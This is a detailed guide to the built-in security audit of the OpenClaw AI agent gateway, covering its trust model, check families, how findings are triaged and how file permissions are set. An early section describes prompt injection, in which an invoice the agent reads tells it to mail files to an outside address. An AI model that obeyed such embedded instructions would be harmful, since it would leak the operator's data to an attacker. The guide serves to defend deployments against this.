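# Security audits built into AI agent gateways: what to check right after installation

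## What an agent gateway is and what its built-in audit inspects

An agent gateway is a long-running program that connects chat applications to a large language model and lets the model act on a computer. Its owner writes a message on a phone, and the model can respond by running a shell command, reading a file or writing to someone else. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant of this kind that people install on their own machines. A careless setting can give a stranger the same abilities, so OpenClaw includes a command, `openclaw security audit`, that checks the installation for unsafe settings. The operator (the person who installs, configures and controls the gateway) can run it right after setup.

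### The path of one message

According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a host runs a single gateway process that holds all the messaging connections: WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat. Each connected service is called a channel. The operator's programs, such as the command line and the web interface, connect to the same process, by default on port 18789 at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The bind setting determines which addresses the gateway accepts connections on.

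Suppose the operator asks the assistant over Telegram which invoices in a folder are still unpaid. The steps below, after the sender check, follow the sequence in FreeAcademy's *Understanding the Gateway*.

1. Telegram delivers the message, and the gateway checks the sender against the DM policy, the rule for who may start a direct conversation. The usual default is pairing: an unknown sender gets a code, and the gateway ignores that person until the operator approves it. For group chats there is a separate group policy, often with an allowlist, which is an explicit list of permitted people or rooms.
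2. The gateway converts the message into a common format and matches it to a session, the running conversation it belongs to.
3. It assembles the context for the model: the message, stored memory, configuration and any skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for the agent. It sends all this to the model as a prompt.
4. The model replies with a request for a tool, meaning an action such as running a command or writing a file. Here it requests a command that prints the invoices. The gateway, not the model, runs the command.
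5. The output goes back to the model, which may request more tools. When it produces an answer instead, the gateway sends the text to Telegram.

In step 4, the conversation leads to an action on the machine. For a single trusted operator, OpenClaw by default runs shell commands on the host without an approval prompt. To restrict this, the operator can confine tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment that is usually a container.

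The model reads the invoices as well as the question. If an invoice contains an instruction to mail the folder to an outside address, the model may follow it. This is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The check in step 1 does not help because the operator did send the message.

Three more parts of the system matter to the audit. Plugins are add-ons whose code loads into the gateway itself. Nodes are phones or other computers that connect to the gateway and let it run commands on them, including commands that use the camera, record the screen or get the device's location. The state directory, by default `~/.openclaw`, holds the configuration, credentials and conversation records.

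### One trust boundary per gateway

A trust boundary separates those who may control the agent from those who may not. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one trust boundary per gateway, around a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares its authority to use tools. For example, a colleague who can message an agent with access to the operator's mail can in effect read that mail.

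By default, giving each person a separate agent on the same gateway does not isolate their sessions. Any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read, search and message every other agent's sessions, so it can read other users' transcripts. OpenClaw has settings that narrow this access, but they are meant for separating one operator's personas. For people who do not trust each other, it recommends separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate hosts. It also treats anyone who can edit the state directory as a trusted operator, which is why so many of the audit's checks cover file permissions.

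The trust model also determines what the audit treats as a problem. Shell access without approval prompts is an intended default, so it is not by itself evidence of a bug. When agents can read one another's sessions, the audit reports an `info` finding in a plain setup with several agents, and a `warn` only if other settings suggest that the people involved are not equally trusted. OpenClaw's maintainers likewise close vulnerability reports that consist of prompt injection alone, with no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. The gateway is not designed to keep hostile users apart, and passing every check does not change that.

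Within that boundary OpenClaw ranks its defences:

- **Identity** comes first: decide who can talk to the agent.
- **Scope** comes next: decide where the agent can act, through group allowlists, tool restrictions, sandboxing and device permissions.
- **The model** comes last: assume that someone will manipulate it, and arrange things so that the damage stays small.

OpenClaw recommends this order because, in its view, things usually go wrong when "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." A model that resists manipulation well is still useful, but nobody can tell from a configuration file how well it resists. A program can check the first two layers because they are largely settings.

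A new installation should already have most of these settings right. OpenClaw's *Security* lists the defaults for an ordinary host as a loopback bind, pairing on most chat channels and allowlisted group access. Documented exceptions include container images, which start with an exposed bind, and a few workspace channels, which trust every member of the workspace. OpenClaw presents the audit as the way to check whether an installation has drifted from its defaults, but for someone who installed from a container image, the first run also checks the defaults themselves.

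### What kind of test the audit is

The audit applies simple, fixed rules to the configuration and to file metadata such as permissions and paths. In the January 2026 source code, published with *feat(security): expand audit and safe --fix* by Clawdbot (OpenClaw's name at the time), the audit warns if a token for incoming webhooks is shorter than 24 characters. It also warns if a configured model's name matches a pattern for GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. The check for cloud-synced folders looks for strings such as "dropbox" or "icloud" in the path of the state directory or configuration file. It would miss a sync service that is not on its short list, and it would flag an ordinary folder with "dropbox" in its name.

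Other rules combine settings. One January check reports a critical finding if at least one channel or account has an open group policy and the operator has not switched off elevated tools (an extra level of access for approved senders). The combination is dangerous because strangers can reach the model through an open room and get it to use the tools for them.

Each check's name begins with a prefix that shows its family. The examples and severities below come from OpenClaw's reference catalogue, *Security audit checks*, as of December 2026.

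| Prefix | What the audit inspects | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fs.` | Permissions, links and location of sensitive files | `fs.config.perms_writable` | critical |
| `gateway.` | Bind, login, proxies and remote access | `gateway.bind_no_auth` | critical |
| `channels.` | Who can reach the agent on each channel | `channels.telegram.dm.open` | critical |
| `hooks.` | Webhooks, through which other programs trigger the agent | `hooks.token_reuse_gateway_token` | critical |
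| `browser.` | Remote control of a web browser | `browser.control_no_auth` | critical |
| `sandbox.`, `tools.` | Isolation and command execution | `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off` | warn |
| `plugins.`, `skills.` | Origin and integrity of add-ons | `plugins.extensions_no_allowlist` | warn |
| `security.exposure.` | Open access combined with powerful tools | `security.exposure.open_groups_with_elevated` | critical |
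| `security.trust_model.` | Signs that several people share a personal gateway | `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic` | warn |
| `models.` | Small models combined with risky tools | `models.small_params` | critical or info |

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of security test, and three of them are easy to confuse with this one.

A vulnerability scan compares installed software with a database of known flaws. The command `hermes security audit` does this for Hermes Agent, a gateway from the AI company Nous Research. According to its source code, the command gathers names and exact version numbers from the gateway's Python environment, the requirements of installed plugins, and configured MCP servers (outside programs that supply an agent with tools). It looks each one up in OSV.dev, a public vulnerability database, and prints any known flaws along with the versions that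 fix them. It skips requirements that give only a version range, because wrong matches would lead users to ignore the output. The closest check in OpenClaw's catalogue warns when Node.js, which OpenClaw runs on, is older than a recommended security patch.

OpenClaw's *Security CLI* explains that its plain audit only reads configuration and files, and does not try to break in as a penetration test would. A deep audit, run with `--deep`, also scans add-on code and connects to the live gateway to test whether it responds and accepts the login. It does not try to manipulate the model into misbehaving.

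The audit takes a snapshot, while runtime monitoring watches the agent as it acts. If somebody loosens a setting after the audit, the audit won't detect the change until its next run, so OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* advises running it after any configuration change and before exposing the gateway to a network. The audit also doesn't replace a review of past activity. Clawdbot's January instructions for a suspected break-in told operators to search the logs and transcripts for unexpected tool calls before running the audit again.

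### The parts of a finding

Each result of the audit is a finding. Clawdbot's January code gives it four required fields and an optional fifth. One of the project's own tests creates a configuration file that pulls in a second file, `extra.json5`, and sets the second file's permissions to 644. The audit then produces this finding:

| Field | Content in this case | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `checkId` | `fs.config_include.perms_world_readable` | Fixed name for looking up or filtering the finding |
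| `severity` | `critical` | One of `critical`, `warn` or `info` |
| `title` | Config include file is world-readable | Short description |
| `detail` | The file's path, `mode=644`, and a note that such files can contain tokens | The evidence on this machine |
| `remediation` | `chmod 600`, followed by the path | Suggested repair (optional field) |

In Unix notation, 644 describes a file's permissions, with one digit each for the file's owner, the owner's group and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted, where read is 4, write is 2 and execute is 1. The owner can therefore read and write this file (4 + 2), and all other users of the machine can read it.

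The code tests the permission digits in a fixed order and stops at the first match. If the group or everyone else can write to the file, the finding is critical. If they can't, but everyone can read it, the finding is also critical, under a different check ID. If only the group can read it, the finding is a warning. Mode 664 therefore produces a critical finding for a writable file, 640 produces a warning, and 600 produces no finding. The suggested fix, `chmod 600`, lets only the owner read or write the file.

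The same check ID can have different severities. Some checks in the December catalogue report `warn` or `critical` depending on the rest of the configuration, such as whether other machines can reach the gateway. Severities also change between releases, so an operator comparing two reports needs to know which version produced each. In January, using the same token for webhooks and the gateway login produced a warning, but by December the same check was critical.

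### Origin and growth

The audit arrived in the same month as a large change to the defaults. Before release 2026.1.8, a bot with no configured allowlist could be open to anyone, and Telegram bots that strangers could find by searching were especially exposed. That release locked down direct messages on six channels and made pairing the default, and OpenClaw urged users to update as soon as possible (*clawdbot 2026.1.8*, 2026). Users could still restore the old behaviour by setting the policy to open and adding a wildcard to the allowlist, so a later edit could undo the safe defaults.

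The command followed within about a week. Clawdbot (2026) announced an expanded `clawdbot security audit` in release 2026.1.14-1, dated 15 January. The project was renamed Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 29 January, according to Tenable's *Agentic AI security*, so instructions from those first weeks use the older command name.

The January expansion put 21 check IDs into a new source file, alongside existing checks on the gateway, browser control, logging and file permissions. In February, release 2026.2.12 added checks on how webhooks choose a session (OpenClaw, 2026). Later that month, the beta of release 2026.2.24 added the check for gateways that several people appear to share (OpenClaw, 2026). The guide *Security audit command reference* gives a total of more than 70 check IDs in 14 categories. The official catalogue had 123 rows in December.

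These counts are not strictly comparable. Some December rows are templates that generate a separate ID for each channel, and OpenClaw describes the list as not exhaustive. For instance, it omits `security.trust_model.group_scope_main`, a check that appears elsewhere in the documentation. The December list also omits some older checks, such as the January warning about using one token for both webhooks and browser control.

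### Comparable commands in other gateways

Derivatives of OpenClaw tend to include its audit; openskynet, for example, documents the same command under the same name. Hermes Agent is a separate product, and its `hermes security audit` is the package scan described above. Hermes relies mainly on documentation for checking settings. Nous Research's *Security* gives operators a ten-point manual checklist, which includes setting explicit allowlists, running commands in a container and never running the gateway as the root user. The gateway also logs a warning at startup if no user allowlist exists, and `hermes doctor` diagnoses configuration and dependency problems, according to Nous Research's *CLI Commands Reference*. Hermes includes tools for migrating from OpenClaw, but if users switch and run the similarly named audit, it will list vulnerable packages without showing who can message the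 agent.

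## Running the first audit

The operator should run the first audit before opening a chat channel or allowing remote access, while a bad setting can still do little harm. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of autonomous agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw instances reachable from the internet in late March 2026. Attackers could run code on more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. The paper attributes the exposure to misconfigured Docker containers, cloud deployments and operators' own choices.

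The work goes in this order:

1. Confirm the installed version and check that the gateway is running.
2. Record an inventory of the host, login method, channels and tools.
3. Run the plain audit and save its report as JSON, a text format that other programs can read.
4. Run the deep audit and save that report too.
5. Triage the findings (sort them by urgency), and only then change settings.

OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* calls for the inventory and both audits before anyone opens access. It also includes running `openclaw doctor`, which looks for configuration problems, before the audits and `openclaw health` after them.

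### Confirming the version and the running gateway

To verify a new installation, OpenClaw suggests running `openclaw --version`, `openclaw doctor` and `openclaw gateway status`. On a healthy system, the last command prints `Runtime: running` and `Connectivity probe: ok`.

The version matters because the audit checks settings, and some weaknesses are in OpenClaw's own code. OSV's *CVE-2026-22174* (2026) reports that versions before 2026.2.22 included a login token in the traffic they sent to a local port to check whether Chrome was reachable. Another program listening on that port could capture the token and use it to log in to the gateway. Updating fixes this, and an operator can tell from the version number whether an update is needed.

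The version also determines which checks the audit runs and how it rates their severity, and releases come often. According to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), the project shipped 106 releases in 230 days before the large update of 30 August 2026. The first two parts of a version number give the year and month, so OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* is a release from October 2026.

`openclaw --version` gives the version of the command-line program. The running gateway may be older, for instance if nobody restarted it after an update. According to OpenClaw, the JSON output of `openclaw gateway status` includes the gateway's own version when the gateway reports it. Similarly, the audit's warning about an outdated Node.js covers only the copy of Node.js that runs the audit, and the gateway may use a different one.

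Two more mismatches can make an audit misleading:

- **The wrong configuration file.** The default state directory is in the user's home folder. An operator logged in under a different account from the gateway's may therefore audit the wrong installation. `openclaw gateway status` prints the configuration paths of both the command line and the gateway service, so the operator can compare them.
- **An edit that never took effect.** If someone edits the file and the result is invalid, the running gateway skips the edit and keeps its previous settings, according to OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks*. The file then no longer describes the running gateway. `openclaw config validate` tests the file for such errors.

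### Recording the inventory

The audit can't check whether the settings match what the operator intended. For example, if a Telegram allowlist still contains the ID of a colleague who left last month, the audit won't flag the entry, because an allowlist is a safe policy. The operator can find it by comparing the list with a written record of who should have access.

The runbook's inventory covers the following items. The questions in the second column are examples of what each record helps to answer.

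| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Host, operating-system user and state directory | Which files should the audit inspect, and what else can this user reach? |
| Gateway address and bind setting | Which machines can connect? |
| Login method and where the token or password comes from | Who holds the secret, and where would the operator change it? |
| Each enabled channel, and whether it accepts direct messages, groups or webhooks | Who can send text to the agent? |
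| Agents that remote senders can reach | Which agent would a stranger be talking to? |
| Tools, sandbox mode and elevated access for each of those agents | What could that stranger get the agent to do? |
| Outside accounts and credentials available to those agents | How much damage could follow beyond this machine? |
| Location of the configuration and credential backups | How can the operator undo a bad change? |

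The row on outside accounts needs particular care because two installations can produce identical findings even if one agent has access to an empty test mailbox and the other to a company's accounts. The operator has to consider that difference when deciding how urgent a finding is.

### What each mode reads and changes

| Command | What it reads or contacts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw security audit` | Configuration and files | Nothing |
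| `openclaw security audit --deep` | The same, plus the live gateway, add-on code and checks supplied by plugins | No settings |
| `openclaw security audit --fix` | The same as the plain audit, after making repairs | Open group policies and loose file permissions |
| `openclaw security audit --json` | The same as the plain audit | Only the format of the output |

Operators can combine the options. For example, `--deep --json` produces a deep report in JSON.

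OpenClaw's plain audit does not load plugins' runtime code, so that a routine audit doesn't have to start every installed plugin. A plugin can supply its own security checks, but those run only with `--deep`. Since these checks are code from the plugin's author, an operator who has doubts about a plugin should read the plain report before running the deep audit. If a plugin's check crashes, the report includes a warning with the plugin's name.

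Some settings refer to a secret stored elsewhere instead of containing it. The audit tries to look up the secrets it needs without changing anything. If one is unavailable, the audit continues and records the problem under `secretDiagnostics`. The operator should check that field, because a missing secret can leave part of the installation unchecked. For example, the audit may be unable to examine a chat account fully without its token.

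Similarly, the audit can't check whether the webhook token is the same as a gateway password that the operator supplies only at startup, because that password isn't in the configuration. Running `openclaw security audit --auth password --password <password>` gives the audit the password so it can compare the two.

The deep audit scans the code of plugins and skills for suspicious patterns, up to fixed limits on the number and size of files. In early 2026, the test of the live gateway had a five-second limit, according to *Security audit command reference*.

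### Saving the report before using `--fix`

With `--fix`, the command makes its repairs before it runs the audit, so the report describes the repaired installation. If other users of the server could write to the configuration file, `--fix` makes the file private and the finding doesn't appear in the report. But one of those users may already have changed the settings, and an operator who never saw the finding has no reason to check for changes.

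Adding `--json` to `--fix` preserves part of this information by listing the repairs alongside the final report, but the output still doesn't fully describe the original state. If the repair step fails unexpectedly, the command exits with status 1 without running the audit.

*Security audit command reference* instead recommends running `--fix` first to clear the simple problems, then dealing with the rest by hand. This is quicker, and the operator may lose little on a machine that only one person has ever used. On a shared server, or one that has already been online, having a report from before any fixes justifies the extra minute. The same caution applies to `openclaw doctor --fix`, which can replace a reused webhook token or restore an earlier configuration.

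On Linux or macOS, these commands save the version and both reports:

```bash
umask 077
mkdir -p ~/openclaw-audit
openclaw --version > ~/openclaw-audit/version.txt
openclaw security audit --json > ~/openclaw-audit/plain.json
openclaw security audit --deep --json > ~/openclaw-audit/deep.json
```

The first line makes new files readable only by their owner, which matters because an audit report lists an installation's weak points. ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security*, a page about a skill that automates audits, warns that shared output can reveal a deployment's layout, tools and channel setup. Operators should therefore check a report before pasting it into a forum or a chat with an outside assistant.

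The program `jq` can extract parts of a saved report. The first command below prints the number of findings at each severity, and the second lists the critical check IDs:

```bash
jq '.summary' ~/openclaw-audit/plain.json
jq '.findings[] | select(.severity=="critical") | .checkId' ~/openclaw-audit/plain.json
```

### When the live check fails

If the deep audit can't connect to the gateway or log in, it adds a `gateway.probe_failed` finding with severity `warn`. The gateway may have stopped, or the audit may have tried the wrong address or used the wrong token. A separate warning, `gateway.probe_auth_secretref_unavailable`, means the audit could not look up the login secret. A common reason is that the gateway service receives the secret at startup but the operator's shell does not.

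The command `openclaw gateway probe` helps to narrow down the cause. OpenClaw documents these results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No target is reachable | Nothing accepted a connection at the addresses the command tried |
| `Capability: pairing-pending` | The gateway answered, but the operator still has to approve this client |
| `Read probe: limited - missing scope: operator.read` | The connection worked, but these credentials don't allow the client to read the gateway's status |
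| `Read probe: failed` after `Connect: ok` | The connection worked, but later status requests failed or timed out |
| `multiple_gateways` | More than one gateway answered, or the command couldn't tell whether the answers came from the same one |

The last result can reveal a forgotten second gateway, which needs its own audit. If an operator passes an address with `--url`, the command ignores the stored credentials, so the operator must also supply the token or password.

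A failed live check does not show whether the gateway is secure. If the audit used an old token, for example, the check can fail while the gateway is still accepting connections from the whole office network. The audit's findings about configuration and files are still valid.

The audit connects with the operator's own credentials, so a successful check shows that the operator can get in, not that the gateway would refuse anyone else. Operators following the runbook therefore run a separate test after each change in exposure to confirm that the gateway rejects an unauthorized sender or browser.

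### An example installation

The following hypothetical installation shows how settings lead to audit findings. Someone has hurriedly set up OpenClaw on a Linux server and made it easy to reach from anywhere. The findings follow from the rules in OpenClaw's catalogue of checks and its published source code rather than from an actual run, so a real report could differ.

| Setting | Finding | Severity |
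|---|---|---|
| The state directory has mode 755 | `fs.state_dir.perms_readable` | warn |
| The configuration file has mode 664 | `fs.config.perms_writable` | critical |
| Anyone can send the agent a direct message on Telegram | `channels.telegram.dm.open` | critical |
| The Discord group policy is open, shell commands are enabled and the sandbox is off | `security.exposure.open_channels_with_exec` | warn or critical |
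| The same combination | `security.exposure.open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs` | warn or critical |
| Both Telegram and Discord admit people the operator doesn't know | `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic` | warn |
| The gateway accepts connections from the local network, with a 12-character token | `gateway.token_too_short` | warn |
| The gateway has no list of allowed browser origins | `gateway.control_ui.allowed_origins_required` | critical |

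Browser origins are the web addresses from which a page may connect to the gateway's web interface. The catalogue requires a list of them once other machines can reach the interface.

This installation would have at least three critical findings. The two `security.exposure` checks could raise the number to five, depending on how the operator has configured shell commands. Settings that the example does not specify, such as elevated tools and limits on repeated login attempts, could add more findings.

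The installation passes the `gateway.bind_no_auth` check, which looks for a gateway that other machines can reach without a shared secret. The 12-character token satisfies this check, and its short length triggers only a separate warning. The published code sets the threshold for that warning at 24 characters.

### Which findings to deal with first

OpenClaw recommends working through findings in this order:

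1. **Open access combined with tools.** Restrict direct messages and groups first, with pairing or allowlists. Then tighten the tools and the sandbox.
2. **Public network exposure.** Fix this immediately. OpenClaw includes a gateway that listens on the local network in this group, as well as one with no login.
3. **Remote browser control.** Treat it like operator access, because whoever controls the browser can use the accounts it is logged in to.
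4. **File permissions.** Make sure that other users of the machine can't read the configuration, credentials or other state.
5. **Plugins.** Load only those that the operator explicitly trusts.

The order roughly follows how little access an attacker needs. In the example, anyone with a Telegram account can send the agent a request, and the agent can run shell commands outside a sandbox. Attacking the gateway's login requires a connection to the local network, and tampering with the configuration file requires access to the server through a suitable user account. The operator should therefore close Telegram and Discord to strangers first, then fix the gateway's network settings, and finally correct the permissions. The example has no findings about browser control or plugins. The web interface's missing origins count as network exposure because browser control refers to a browser that the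 agent operates.

This triage order differs from sorting by severity. The short token, a warning, is in the second group, ahead of the writable configuration file, which is critical but in the fourth. Under the runbook, operators must resolve all critical findings before opening access and may accept a warning only if it is intentional and documented. They can use the triage order to decide where to start and the severities to decide what they must finish before opening the gateway.

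Local circumstances can justify a different order. On a university server with hundreds of user accounts, a configuration file that a large group can edit may be as urgent as an open chat channel. A plugin the operator suspects is malicious should also move to the top of the list, because its code already runs inside the gateway.

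## Checking file permissions and stored secrets

The example installation has two permission findings: a state directory with mode 755 and a configuration file with mode 664. These may matter little on a laptop with one user, but on a shared server they can let a colleague read the operator's gateway token or change who can give the agent orders.

### How to read a permission mode

As in the earlier 644 example, the three digits of a mode set permissions for the file's owner, its group (a named set of accounts) and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of the permissions it grants, where read is 4, write is 2 and execute is 1. Each sum has only one breakdown, so a 5 always means read and execute (4 + 1).

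| Mode | Owner | Group | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 755 | 4 + 2 + 1: everything | 4 + 1: read, execute | 4 + 1: read, execute |
| 664 | 4 + 2: read, write | 4 + 2: read, write | 4: read |
| 644 | 4 + 2: read, write | 4: read | 4: read |
| 640 | 4 + 2: read, write | 4: read | 0: nothing |
| 700 | 4 + 2 + 1: everything | 0: nothing | 0: nothing |
| 600 | 4 + 2: read, write | 0: nothing | 0: nothing |

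The same permission has a different effect on a file and on a directory:

| Permission | On a file | On a directory |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See the contents | List the names of the entries |
| Write | Change the contents | Create, rename and delete entries (this also requires execute) |
| Execute | Run the file as a program | Pass through to the entries inside |

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends permissions of 700 for directories and 600 for files, which deny all access to the group and everyone else. The owner needs execute permission on a directory to reach anything in it, but a configuration file doesn't need it because it isn't a program.

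Looser modes usually come from a system default. A program typically requests 666 for a new file and 777 for a new directory, and the system then removes the permissions listed in the account's umask. The common umask 022 produces 644 for files and 755 for directories. A umask of 002 produces 664 and 775, and 077 produces 600 and 700.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.17 created session transcripts with default permissions so broad that other local users could read them, including any secrets in tool output. OpenClaw's advisory says that this exposure depended partly on the machine's umask, and that new transcripts now get mode 600.

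### What a reader or writer of each file gains

The audit's `fs.` checks cover the paths below.

| Path | What a reader gains | What a writer gains |
|---|---|---|
| State directory | The names of the files and folders in it | The ability to add, replace or delete them |
| `openclaw.json` and the files it includes | Gateway tokens, provider settings and allowlists | Control over the login, tool policy and allowlists |
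| `credentials` folder | Channel logins, such as WhatsApp's, and lists of approved senders | The ability to approve a sender without the operator |
| Model login profiles | API keys and other tokens for model providers | The ability to substitute another provider account |
| Session store | Private messages, file contents, command output and pasted secrets | The ability to alter the agent's record of a conversation |
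| Gateway log | Tool summaries, errors, web addresses and possibly credentials | The ability to remove traces |

OpenClaw keeps each channel's approved senders in the `credentials` folder, in a file such as `telegram-allowFrom.json`. A colleague who can change that file can add their own Telegram ID and skip the pairing code.

Some of these paths changed during 2026. In April, each agent had separate files for login profiles and session records. By July, OpenClaw kept both in one database per agent, `openclaw-agent.sqlite`, so anyone who can read that file gets both the model keys and the conversations. The December checks on login profiles cover the database, its accompanying files and the old `auth-profiles.json`. An upgraded installation may still contain old transcripts, which need the same protection.

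The December catalogue lists no separate check for `state/openclaw.sqlite`, which holds login tokens for MCP servers, or for the `sandboxes` folder, where copies of files can accumulate. A state directory with mode 700 keeps other users away from these files as well, which makes it the most valuable single setting in this family. On Linux, the following command finds loose files anywhere in the directory:

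```bash
find ~/.openclaw/ -name node_modules -prune -o -type f -perm /077 -print
```

It lists every file on which the group or other users have any permission, except those in the third-party code folders that come with plugins.

### The order of the tests

In the April 2026 source code, OpenClaw checks the main configuration file in the same order as the included file described earlier. The possible findings, in order, are `fs.config.perms_writable`, `fs.config.perms_world_readable` and `fs.config.perms_group_readable`.

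The tests check individual bits of the mode. In binary, 664 is 110 110 100. The fifth bit from the left, which is the group's write permission, is 1, so the example's configuration file produces the first finding. In mode 644, that bit and the one for others' write permission are both 0, so a file with that mode produces the second finding.

The tests stop at the first match, so the report on the example lists that other people can write to the file but not that every user can read it. The suggested repair, `chmod 600`, fixes both problems, but an operator who reads only the finding's title may not realize that the tokens in the file were also exposed and may need replacing. The exposure is visible only in the finding's detail, which gives the mode as 664.

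The state directory has a more lenient scale:

1. If others can write to the directory, the finding is critical.
2. If only the group can write to it, the finding is a warning.
3. If the group or others can read it, the finding is also a warning.

The example's mode, 755, gives only the owner write permission, so the first two tests find nothing. The third matches and produces `fs.state_dir.perms_readable`. The two findings are worse together because the directory lets every user pass through it. Any account on the server can therefore read the gateway token, unless the operator's home directory blocks access. Members of the file's group can also rewrite the configuration.

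OpenClaw tests the remaining files in a similar way. The table below lists the severities, which are the same in the April code and the December catalogue.

| Path | Others can write | Only the group can write | Others can read | Only the group can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State directory | critical | warn | warn | warn |
| Configuration and included files | critical | critical | critical | warn |
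| `credentials` folder | critical | critical | warn | warn |
| Model login profiles | critical | critical | warn | warn |
| Session store | no test | no test | warn | warn |
| Gateway log | no test | no test | warn | warn |

Some of these ratings are hard to justify on a shared machine. The audit rates a configuration file that everyone can read as critical because it may contain tokens, but it gives only a warning when everyone can read the login profiles, which exist to hold API keys. An operator should treat exposed login profiles as at least as urgent.

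The warning for a state directory that the group can write to is also too mild. If the directory has mode 775 and the configuration file inside it has mode 600, a member of the group can't edit the file but can rename it and put a new one in its place, because the directory's permissions control who can add and rename files. A setting called the sticky bit prevents this, but it is uncommon outside shared temporary folders. The permission tests don't check who owns a file, so they would not detect the change of owner.

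If other users can read the state directory but not write to it, the audit gives a warning, while a threat model from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rates the problem critical. Which rating is right depends on the files inside. Other users can see only the file names if every file has mode 600, but they may be able to read whole conversations if some of the files are transcripts from before version 2026.2.17.

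A finding about the group can also be harmless. Many Linux distributions give each new user a private group with no other members, in which case mode 640 exposes nothing. On a Mac, ordinary accounts normally share a group called `staff`. The audit doesn't look up a group's members, so the operator has to. On Linux, this command prints the mode, owner and group of the configuration file:

```bash
stat -c '%a %U %G' ~/.openclaw/openclaw.json
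```

`getent group` followed by the group's name then lists its additional members. It doesn't show accounts that have the group as their primary one.

The tests also have two blind spots:

- **Directories that people can enter but not list.** The state directory's tests ignore the execute permission. With mode 711, other users can't list the directory but can open a file whose name they know, and OpenClaw's file names are public. The directory passes its own tests.
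- **Files that the audit can't inspect.** If the audit fails to get a file's permissions, it skips the permission tests without a finding. An operator who runs it from an account that cannot enter the gateway's state directory may therefore get a report with no complaint about the configuration file.

The log test in the April code runs only if the operator has set a log file in the configuration. Operators who use the default location should check that file's permissions by hand.

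### A readable file inside a closed directory

If the state directory, `.openclaw`, has mode 700, only its owner and administrators can read the configuration file inside it, even if the file has mode 644. Opening the file requires execute permission on every directory in its path, and mode 700 denies other users that permission on `.openclaw`.

The audit still reports a critical finding, `fs.config.perms_world_readable`, because it checks each path separately. This is a false alarm about the current risk. If the directory has had mode 700 since installation, the finding is no reason to replace the tokens.

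The alarm is still useful because the file has only one layer of protection. If someone later changes the directory to 755, perhaps to let a backup program in, every account can read the tokens. A copy of the file can also keep mode 644 outside the closed directory. The fix takes one command and has no obvious downside, so the operator should make it.

Whether other local users can read a secret also depends on the permissions of the directories that contain it. GitLab's *GHSA-cqmh-pcgr-q42f* (2026) describes an AxonFlow plugin for OpenClaw that left its registration credentials readable by other local users if the home directory had the conventional mode 755. Mode 700 on the home directory would have blocked that access despite the plugin's mistake.

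The other advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-RWP6-7W3Q-75FQ* (2026), concerns OpenClaw's recovery feature. In version 2026.4.23, restoring a damaged configuration could leave `openclaw.json` with broader permissions than the operator intended. A file that passed the first audit could later become readable to other users, even if nobody changed its permissions by hand. Version 2026.4.24 fixed the problem. For earlier versions, GitHub advises checking the file after any recovery on a shared machine.

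A Linux operator can run `namei -l ~/.openclaw/openclaw.json` to see the permissions of every directory on the path. The output shows whether other users can reach the file now, which the audit doesn't show.

### Symbolic links and synced folders

A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path. Some people keep their configuration files in one managed folder and put a link where each program expects its file. The audit warns if either the state directory or the configuration file is a symbolic link, because whoever controls the target also controls OpenClaw's settings.

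When the configuration file is a link, the audit checks whether other users can write to the target, but not whether they can read it. OpenClaw (2026) has an automated test for this behaviour. It creates a configuration file with mode 444, which everyone can read and nobody can write to, and links to it from a private state directory. The audit should then warn about the link and report no finding about permissions.

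The target's name in that test, `managed-openclaw.json`, suggests that another tool generates the file and makes it readable on purpose, which would explain the exception. The file can still contain tokens, so an operator whose configuration is a symlink should check the target's permissions directly. On Linux, `stat -L -c %a ~/.openclaw/openclaw.json` follows the link and prints the target's mode.

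The December catalogue describes linked configuration files as unsupported for writes and recommends using a regular file or setting `OPENCLAW_CONFIG_PATH` to the real location. Setting the variable to the real location of the file from the test would not change the risk, but under the April rules it would replace the warning with a critical finding, because the file would no longer be behind a link and everyone can read it.

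The `fs.synced_dir` warning concerns folders that a service such as Dropbox or iCloud copies to its servers and the operator's other devices. Mode 600 on the local files doesn't protect those copies, so a stolen tablet or a shared cloud account could expose the gateway token and conversation records.

The check looks for service names in the path, so it can miss even a service on its list. For example, a Mac can sync its Documents folder through iCloud, but the path of a state directory in `~/Documents` may not contain "icloud". The operator should move the state directory out of the synced folder. The service may keep old versions of the files, so the operator should also delete those and replace any tokens they contain.

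### Windows access lists

Windows gives each file an access control list instead of a three-digit mode. Each entry names a user or group and the rights it has. The audit reads the list with a Windows tool called `icacls` and sorts the entries into three classes:

| Class | Accounts | Treated like |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The current user, the system account and administrators | The owner |
| World | Everyone, Authenticated Users and Users | Others |
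| Group | Any other user or group | The group |

The audit then runs the same tests in the same order as on Unix. If Everyone can read the configuration file, the audit reports a critical finding. If one named colleague can read it, the audit treats that colleague as a group and reports a warning.

The translation is approximate. The audit treats any right whose letters include a D as permission to write, because D stands for delete. It therefore counts RD as write permission, although RD only allows reading data. The audit also ignores entries that deny access, so it may report access that Windows would refuse. A Windows operator who gets a critical finding should read the list in the finding's detail first.

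The audit can also miss unsafe permissions if `icacls` fails. In the published code, it then marks the permissions as unknown and produces no permission finding. OpenClaw is stricter when it loads secrets from a separate file on Windows. By default, it refuses to use the file if it can't verify the access list.

### Passwords and keys in the configuration

`config.secrets.gateway_password_in_config` warns about a gateway password written directly in the configuration file, and `config.secrets.hooks_token_in_config` warns about a webhook token written there. Both checks examine the file's contents rather than its permissions, so setting its mode to 600 doesn't prevent either warning.

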